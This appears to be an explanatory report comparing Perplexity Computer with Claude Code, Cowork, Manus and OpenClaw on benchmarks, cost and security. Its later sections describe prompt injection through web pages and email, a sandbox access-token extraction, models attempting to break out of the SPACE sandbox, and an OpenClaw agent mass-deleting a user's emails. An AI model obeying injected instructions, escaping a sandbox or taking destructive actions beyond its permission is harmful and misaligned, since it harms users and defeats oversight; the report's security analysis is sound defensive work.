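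The complaint about 2026 dates is also hard to interpret. The test was run in 2026, so current news should have had 2026 dates. A judge model that was trained earlier and couldn't search the web could wrongly label a real event as invented. The writer doesn't say whether the judges could search or whether anyone checked the dates by hand. Claude Code may well have invented its news, but the judges' verdict alone isn't enough to show that it did.

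AI judges may also prefer writing by models from their own family. *DRACO* (2026), Perplexity's research benchmark, gives some evidence of this, as it scored the same reports with three judges. Claude Opus 4.6 beat Google's Gemini Deep Research by 0.8 points when a Gemini model was the judge, by 4.9 with GPT-5.2 and by 8.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the four-way test, this bias would probably have raised the Claude judge's scores for Claude Code and Cowork, so it doesn't explain why they lost. But Computer uses models from all four judges' makers, so any of the judges could have favoured it too.

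The writer attributed Computer's wins to its better access to current information, arguing that an app running on a Claude API key doesn't have the same live access to the web. But *DRACO* gave Claude a web search tool through that same API, so Claude Code and Cowork could have built live search into their apps. The news task partly tested whether each agent would do this, which is fair to test, but an app without live search doesn't show a fixed limit of Claude.

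### Two other comparisons

The day after the launch, Gu had both Computer and Claude Code build applications, debug code and carry out longer development jobs. He found that Computer could research, design, write and deploy an application from one prompt, while Claude Code wrote tighter code and was better for debugging and for work on existing programs. He concluded, contrary to his headline, that Computer had not "killed" Claude Code.

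Gu's article has no prompts, times or scores, so readers can't check either finding. He also wrote that Claude Code isn't designed to handle a whole project the way Computer does, but in the AI Blew My Mind test, Claude Code built the news app and put it online through Vercel by itself. His preference for Claude Code for work on existing programs is more believable because it matches Wyndo's experience in *How I Am Testing Perplexity Computer Without Replacing Claude Code*.

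Many readers learned of another comparison second-hand. *OpenClaw vs Claude Cowork vs Perplexity Computer*, a March 2026 article by cucoleadan on the programmers' site DEV, described a test in which Computer and Cowork each had to research AI tools for automating invoices and compare them in a one-page PDF. Computer gave precise prices and linked to its sources. Cowork's report ran over one page, gave a wrong price for one team plan and named its sources without linking to them. The article rated Cowork's report about 90 percent as good as Computer's.

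The writer had studied this test but hadn't run it, and didn't name the person who had. That person was very likely Ganim (2026), in *Claude Cowork vs. Perplexity Computer*, a podcast episode of 6 March. Ganim gave the two agents three identical tasks, and his episode notes list Zoho Invoice, Invoice Ninja and Invoice Sherpa among the tools mentioned. He used the $200 Perplexity plan and the $20 Claude plan, and judged Claude the better value.

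Ganim's test is a useful check on the AI Blew My Mind result because a different person chose the task and Computer again did better on sourced research. Cowork was also at a disadvantage on the cheaper plan, though a wrong price and a second page don't seem to result from reaching a usage limit.

Cowork did better with the user's own files. cucoleadan gave it ten text files of client notes with missing fields and contradictions. Cowork identified each client's main business problem and put the results in a spreadsheet. A reviewer had run the same test on Computer and had to upload each file by hand. Computer recommended ChatGPT to a client whose real problem was a bad website. Different people may have run the two tests, so small differences in the prompt could have affected the advice. The uploads are a more reliable difference, because Cowork reads a folder on the user's machine and Computer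 worked only in the cloud at that time.

### Whether Computer costs four times as much as Cowork

The claim that Computer costs four times as much as Cowork comes from a post on X by the user tommchale, who wrote that "similar tasks" had cost "maybe 4x" as much per unit of work. Articles comparing the two products then repeated the figure. The quoted sentence gives no details of the tasks or the number of credits they used.

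A Cowork user would have trouble measuring the ratio anyway, for the same reason that the AI Blew My Mind writer couldn't price the Claude runs. They can compare the share of each monthly allowance that a task uses, but the result depends on which plans they have and on the date. In mid-March, according to cucoleadan, Anthropic was temporarily allowing paid subscribers twice the usual usage, so for a few weeks a Claude task would have used half its usual share.

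The price ratio also changes with the number of reports. Suppose someone on Perplexity's $20 plan orders property reports like the one in the four-way test, at $9 each, and has to buy all the credits. One report a month costs $29 including the subscription, compared with $20 for Claude. Seven cost $83, about four times the price of Claude, and 20 cost $200, or ten times, if Claude's usage limit allows that many. For someone who needs a single report, better sources may be well worth the extra $9.

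Artificial Analysis' *Comparação de agentes de IA para tarefas gerais*, a comparison of features and prices, lists plans with Cowork or Manus at up to $200 a month, the same as Perplexity Max. Manus charges by the credit, as Computer does. A reader of the AI Blew My Mind article who paid $40 a month for Manus found it unreliable on long tasks but said the company was good about refunding failed ones.

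Part of Computer's price pays for the cloud machine. Cowork's scheduled tasks run only while the user's computer is awake and the app is open, so anyone who wants a report written overnight has to leave the laptop on. Karo told a reader that the two products were similar in many ways, but Computer was "faster, smoother and more expensive." She didn't give times or prices for the same job on both.

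### Claude models on both sides

These tests can't show whether using many models helps, mainly because Computer relied on Claude Opus 4.6 for planning and coding at launch. When Computer beat Claude Code, both systems were built around Claude models. The difference could have come from Computer's other models, Perplexity's search index, its instructions to the agent or the tools in its sandbox.

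The AI Blew My Mind writer doesn't say which Claude model ran in Claude Code and Cowork, and it may not have been Opus 4.6. A medical study, *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, ran both products on Claude Sonnet 4.6 between February and July 2026. If the newsletter's writer also used Sonnet, the test compared different models as well as different systems. Ganim's episode notes don't name a Claude model either.

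*EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of tasks from real workplace sessions, shows how much the system around a model can matter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 0.62 and 0.64 in Claude Code, OpenClaw and DeepAgents, but only 0.458 in Hermes. A poor match between a model and its system can lower its score a lot, but the similar results in the other three suggest that one good system doesn't necessarily have much of an advantage over another.

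The best way to test Perplexity's argument would be to run Computer twice on the same tasks, once with its usual mix of models and once with Claude doing every part it can. A subscriber could try this by assigning the models by hand. None of the reviewers who compared Computer with Claude reported doing so.

### What DRACO measured

Perplexity released the DRACO benchmark on 4 February 2026, according to TestingCatalog, three weeks before it launched Computer. News coverage of the launch mentioned DRACO, but *Perplexity's new Computer is another bet that users need many AI models* made clear that the winning product was Perplexity's deep research service, which searches the web and writes a cited report. DRACO therefore doesn't measure how well Computer builds an app, handles a user's files or works with Gmail.

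The benchmark has 100 research tasks in ten areas, including law, medicine and finance. Perplexity's researchers started with 1,000 difficult requests that users had sent to the service in late 2025. They removed personal details and made the requests more specific. Experts then wrote an average of 39 criteria for each task, about half of them on factual accuracy.

A judge model checks whether a report meets each criterion. Criteria have positive weights if they describe good features and negative weights if they describe faults. The score is the total weight of the criteria the report meets, divided by the total of all the positive weights. For example, a report that earned 20 of a possible 25 points but lost 10 for a false claim would score 10 ÷ 25, or 40 percent.

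Perplexity's service scored 70.5 percent with Claude Opus 4.6. Gemini Deep Research scored 59.0 percent, and OpenAI's service, using its o3 model, scored 52.1 percent. Perplexity wrote the test on which it scored highest, but some of its choices worked against its own product. It picked requests where users had been unhappy with an earlier answer, and whenever its service scored above 90 percent on a task, the experts had to revise that task.

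The bigger problem is the choice of rivals, which didn't include Claude Code, Cowork or Manus. Anthropic didn't offer its research mode through an API, so the researchers tested plain Claude models with web search and a tool for running code.

Still, DRACO offers a useful comparison that the reviewers' tests lack, because it includes the same Claude model with and without Perplexity's system. These are the points that the system added under each judge:

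| Judge | Gain with Claude Opus 4.5 | Gain with Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5 | 10.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.4 | 7.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.6 | 5.4 |

Perplexity's system improved the overall score every time, which supports Srinivas's view that orchestration matters. But it added less to the newer model under all three judges, as the sceptics would expect if better models need less help. Two versions of one model are too few to establish a trend. With Opus 4.6 and the Gemini judge, the system lowered the score in two of the ten areas. The larger drop, from 66.2 to 58.1, was in searches for a hard-to-find fact.

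The results also give some support to choosing a model for each task. Perplexity's service did better with the older Opus 4.5 than with Opus 4.6 in four of the ten areas. There were only 100 tasks, so some of those differences may be chance. Both models also come from Anthropic, so this comparison isn't evidence for using models from several companies.

Anthropic later reported much higher scores on DRACO. By June, Steel.dev's *DRACO* (2026), a leaderboard for the benchmark, listed Claude Mythos 5 at 86.4 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 at 80.4. But Anthropic had used Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. Opus 4.8 scored 58.8 when another company, OpenRouter, tested it with a Gemini judge. Anthropic's scores therefore don't show that Claude had overtaken Perplexity, whose 70.5 came from a third judge. Steel.dev had no score for Computer.

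### Later benchmarks

In June, Perplexity moved deep research into Computer, which made deep research's scores more relevant to the product. *Perplexity Moves Deep Research Into Computer* (2026) reported that the score on BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find obscure information on the web, rose from 40.7 to 83.8 percent. The other gains were smaller. These figures compare the new version with the old one, so they don't show whether either was better than Claude.

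Perplexity compared its new search method, Search as Code, with rivals' systems. The method has a model write a program that runs many searches at once. The Decoder reported that, by Perplexity's own measurements, it beat OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems on four of five benchmarks. On one of them, DeepSearchQA, it scored 0.871 to Anthropic's 0.815 at nearly half the cost per task, according to company posts collected by PulseAugur.

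Perplexity's largest lead was on WANDR, its own benchmark. It first announced a score of 0.386, against 0.152 for the next best system. In fuller results published by GMagazine, Perplexity scored 0.363 and Anthropic 0.249, which cut the lead from about 2.5 times to about 1.5 times. When only completely correct results counted, the scores fell to 0.133 for Perplexity and 0.072 for Anthropic. The Anthropic product in these comparisons was Managed Agents, a service for developers, so they don't establish how Computer compares with Cowork or Claude Code.

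No independent benchmark published in 2026 appears to include Computer, but two 2026 benchmarks tested other Perplexity products. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) tested whether web agents could turn what they found into documents, slides and spreadsheets. Perplexity's browser, Comet, was the best agent, but one of its documents had so many nested bullet points that the researchers called it unpresentable. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), OpenAI's o3 Deep Research covered more of the required material than Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research. The order was the opposite in DRACO, but that benchmark tested a different Perplexity product.

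The Remote Labor Index comes closest to the work Perplexity advertised. According to The Decoder, it consists of 240 real freelance projects, and human evaluators decide whether an agent's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. The published results don't include Computer, but they do include two of its rivals. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Cowork with Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on ten projects (4.17 percent) and Manus 1.6 Max on seven (2.92 percent). The full version of Manus was therefore much closer to Cowork than the Lite version's last places in the newsletter test suggest.

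On the same index, a comparison from March was soon out of date. By the middle of 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, nearly four times Cowork's earlier score, though the evaluators had also improved the software around the model. Anthropic owns the model, but Perplexity could use it too and was testing it on WANDR by August. Better Claude models therefore don't necessarily put Computer at a disadvantage, as long as Anthropic keeps selling access to them at a price Perplexity's customers will pay.

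## Whether it was a better or safer choice than OpenClaw

Launch coverage often compared Computer with OpenClaw, partly because OpenClaw had gone viral only weeks earlier. Karo reported that OpenClaw had 219,000 stars on GitHub, where a star is roughly a bookmark. Srinivas also invited the comparison by bringing up OpenClaw in his interview with Goldman, who wrote that Computer sounded like "an OpenClaw for everyone else". Two days after the launch, PCWorld published *Perplexity Computer is agentic AI like OpenClaw but safer* (2026). Perplexity made the same pitch at its first developer conference in March, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026).

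Both agents can run errands online, write programs and work on a schedule. They differ mainly in who looks after them:

| | Computer at launch | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | Perplexity's cloud | The user's own machine, often a separate one such as a Mac mini |
| Set-up | Sign in and connect accounts | Terminal commands, API keys and permissions |
| Models | 19, assigned by Perplexity's software | Any the user connects, including models on the same machine |
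| Add-ons | A list that Perplexity controls | Plugins from anyone |
| Price | $200 a month, plus extra credits | Free, plus the user's own model bills |

### Set-up, upkeep, customisation and cost

Few people who compared the two describe using both. Karo argued for Computer on launch night but didn't mention testing OpenClaw. openclawai-io.pages.dev, a site that promotes OpenClaw, favored it without mentioning any test of Computer. Perplexity's engineers used both, but the account of their experience comes from Srinivas, whose company sells Computer.

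Computer is clearly easier to set up than OpenClaw. Srinivas didn't say how many hours OpenClaw took his engineers, but its creator, Peter Steinberger, more or less conceded the point. Ten days before Computer came out, he wrote in a blog post quoted in *OpenClaw and OpenAI* (2026) that he next wanted to build "an agent that even my mum can use", which he thought would take a much broader change and a lot more thought about safety. He had no reason to criticize his own software, so his remark is better evidence than Srinivas's.

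OpenClaw also needs more upkeep. Karo reported that Anthropic and Google had started banning, without warning or refunds, flat-rate accounts connected to OpenClaw. Perplexity manages the accounts with model companies for Computer's subscribers. OpenClaw's users also have to install security fixes themselves, and there have been many. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) covered 470 security advisories (published notices of flaws).

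OpenClaw is better for people who want to change how the agent works. It can run commands on the user's machine, control local files and send messages through WhatsApp or iMessage. It can also work offline if the model runs on the same machine. Computer has its own versions of the scheduled jobs and teams of agents that the OpenClaw site lists as advantages. Some of OpenClaw's flexibility is also a security problem. Karo noted that security researchers were worried that the agent can edit the files that define its identity.

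The site calls OpenClaw cheaper, comparing free software with a $200 subscription. That comparison was fair in February, but from March people could use Computer on the $20 plan and buy credits. Neither side published the cost of the same job on both agents. The bans on flat-rate accounts probably pushed some OpenClaw users to pay for each use of a model, which can make long jobs expensive on OpenClaw too.

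The user's time also has a cost. Suppose, to use invented figures, that OpenClaw saves someone $50 a month but takes ten hours to set up and one hour a month to maintain. If that person's time is worth $30 an hour, the monthly saving falls to $20, and recovering the $300 of set-up time takes 15 months. A developer who needs only two hours to set it up would recover the cost in three months.

People could also pay another company to host a similar agent. The Information reported that the start-up Genspark was launching its own version on a rented cloud machine, at $80 or $140 a month. Hosting removes much of the work of running an agent, but the monthly fee also removes much of the price advantage.

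### OpenClaw's relation to OpenAI

Some launch coverage described OpenClaw as an OpenAI product. Business Today (2026) wrote that OpenAI had "recently acquired OpenClaw", which doesn't match what the people involved announced. OpenAI hired OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on 15 February that OpenClaw would "live in a foundation as an open source project" with OpenAI's continued support (Mijares Torres, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, 2026). Steinberger added that OpenAI "already sponsors the project" (quoted in MacStories, *OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger Joins OpenAI*, 2026).

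OpenAI employed OpenClaw's creator and sponsored the project, but neither man said OpenAI had bought the software. People could still run OpenClaw on other companies' models, including Claude.

### Three risks in one claim

Srinivas compared local agents like OpenClaw to malware because they can easily damage data or expose sensitive information. The comparison fairly describes their access, though OpenClaw isn't built to do harm. A cloud sandbox mainly reduces the risk of an agent damaging the user's machine. It does less about other risks, such as the agent misusing the user's connected accounts or the company that runs the agent exposing the data it holds.

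Computer poses much less risk to a user's own computer than OpenClaw does. If Computer deletes the wrong folder or downloads malware, the damage should stay in a virtual machine that Perplexity can throw away. The same mistake by OpenClaw on someone's main laptop could destroy family photos or expose saved passwords. According to The Information, Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies warned their staff not to install OpenClaw on office devices. OpenClaw users can get part of the same protection by running it on a separate machine with nothing important on it.

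In the best-known OpenClaw accident, reported by The Information, the agent began mass-deleting emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, whose field is making AI systems do what people intend. Moving the agent to the cloud alone wouldn't have protected her inbox, because an agent with permission to delete mail can do so from anywhere. She would have needed an email connection that couldn't delete messages, or a step that asked for her approval first. Computer paused for approval in about a quarter of the sessions that Yang and colleagues studied, but a local agent can ask for approval too.

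Connected accounts are also exposed to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or e-mail and the model follows them as if they came from the user. An agent that reads such a page might forward private messages through the user's Gmail connection. The sandbox doesn't block this, because the agent is allowed to send mail through Gmail. The risk is higher because Computer reads so many web pages.

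Computer's one real advantage here was its curated list of integrations, which *Perplexity announces "Computer," an AI agent that assigns work* contrasted with OpenClaw's "Wild West of unverified plugins". Curation makes it harder for an attacker to get a harmful plugin in front of users, but it helps only those who stay on the list, and Moore went outside it for GitHub.

Computer can be riskier than OpenClaw because Perplexity holds users' data. The OpenClaw site argued that cloud execution "just shifts the trust boundary", since users must trust Perplexity with their data, tasks and connections. Perplexity may well guard files better than a careless individual would, but it holds many people's files in one place. In November, Karo still marked Computer down for keeping consumers' data by default.

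The same site claimed that an OpenClaw user's data never leaves the machine, which is true only if the user runs the model locally and keeps the agent away from online services. If OpenClaw uses Claude to summarise an e-mail, for example, the text of that e-mail goes to Anthropic.

### Documented problems with OpenClaw

Researchers found many weaknesses in OpenClaw during 2026. In *Your Agent, Their Asset* (April 2026), Wang, Tu and colleagues tried 12 attack scenarios on a live installation, using four different models. The attacks targeted the abilities, identity and knowledge that OpenClaw keeps between sessions. They concluded that the weaknesses were inherent in the agent's architecture, so a better model wouldn't be enough to fix them.

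User complaints are consistent with this. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) reviewed more than 25,000 Reddit posts and found 162 about security, less than 1 percent of the total. It also examined 180 security problems reported on GitHub. It described the problems as recurring failures to separate what the agent should trust from what it shouldn't, rather than as isolated bugs. The share of posts about security isn't a rate of incidents, since many victims never post and some people who post are only worried.

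This is strong evidence that OpenClaw was risky, but weaker evidence that Computer was safer. Anyone can read OpenClaw's code and publish its flaws, so its long list of advisories partly reflects how many people were looking for them. Wang and colleagues didn't test Computer, but it also keeps a memory between sessions, and at launch it relied on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the four models they tested. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) reports that cybersecurity authorities from several countries classed autonomous agent frameworks in general, not only OpenClaw, as critical attack vectors for 2026.

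### The access token

In March, security researcher Yousif Astarabadi obtained a working access token from Computer's original sandbox, PiunikaWeb reported. Computer used the token to call Claude. Astarabadi used it from his own laptop and saw no charges on his account, so he concluded that he had Perplexity's master key and could use Claude without limit at the company's expense.

Denis Yarats, a co-founder of Perplexity, replied that the token was temporary and tied to Astarabadi's own account. Perplexity billed all use of it to him, with a slight delay, and had recorded 197 billing events. The company revoked the token as soon as it saw his post. Astarabadi accepted the correction about billing but still thought the token shouldn't have worked outside the sandbox. If a malicious web page could trick Computer into revealing a live token, a thief could use it from anywhere until it expired.

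Yarats's reply makes clear who would have paid, but it is not reassuring for subscribers. If Perplexity bills a token's use to the account it belongs to, a thief who used a stolen token would spend the subscriber's credits. Perplexity says it refunds unauthorised purchases, though its published rules don't mention stolen tokens.

Astarabadi took a token from his own session, so he didn't show that anyone could steal another customer's, and PiunikaWeb reported no case of it. He had also told Srinivas and Yarats before he posted. The finding still weakens the launch claim that the environment was locked down, because he got a valuable token out of it within weeks.

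### The new sandbox and the return to the Mac

SPACE, the sandbox that Perplexity introduced in July, addresses this kind of leak. Dotson (2026) reported in *Perplexity launches secure sandbox to make its AI agents secure and powerful* that the company had tried many existing sandboxes and found that several isolated programs well but left passwords and keys exposed. SPACE gives each task a small virtual machine with its own operating system, keeps credentials outside that machine, and destroys it afterwards. When the agent needs to reach another service, software outside the sandbox adds the credential to the request and checks that the destination is allowed.

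If this works as designed, a malicious page can't trick the agent into revealing a key, because the agent never has it. But the agent can still use the access that the key provides, so someone could fool it into sending an e-mail through Gmail even though it doesn't know the password.

Goodtech's *Agents IA en roue libre* (2026) reports a test by Perplexity itself in which nine leading models made 118 attempts to break out of SPACE, Computer's sandbox, and none reached the host system. Perplexity released SPACE as open-source software in October, according to Albergotti's *Perplexity to give away its AI security software* (2026). Outsiders can now look for flaws in it, as they had long done with OpenClaw, but the release doesn't include the rest of Computer.

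Two weeks after Srinivas criticised the access given to local agents and compared them to malware, Perplexity unveiled Personal Computer, which has full access to the files and applications on a Mac. According to OODA Loop, Perplexity called it more secure than OpenClaw because the user has to confirm every action and the software logs its actions. Confirmation could have saved Yue's inbox, but people who have to approve dozens of harmless steps tend to stop reading them, and an agent that waits for approval can't do much overnight.

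October's local mode reduces the risk to data held by a provider. Voorhees (2026) explained in *Perplexity Computer's Local-First Approach to Agents* that this mode runs in a sandbox on the Mac and sends data to the cloud only if the user agrees. Perplexity recommends at least 36 gigabytes of memory, which rules out many Macs. The local models are versions of the open model Qwen, so users may still want a cloud model for harder jobs.

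With local mode, Computer can offer much of the privacy that OpenClaw's supporters had claimed as their advantage, and with less set-up. In March, Nvidia also introduced NemoClaw, services that it said would make OpenClaw more secure. By the end of the year, it was therefore hard to tell which product was safer from where the agent ran. With either one, a person could summarise confidential contracts entirely on a Mac, but would lose some privacy by asking the agent to look something up online or e-mail the result.
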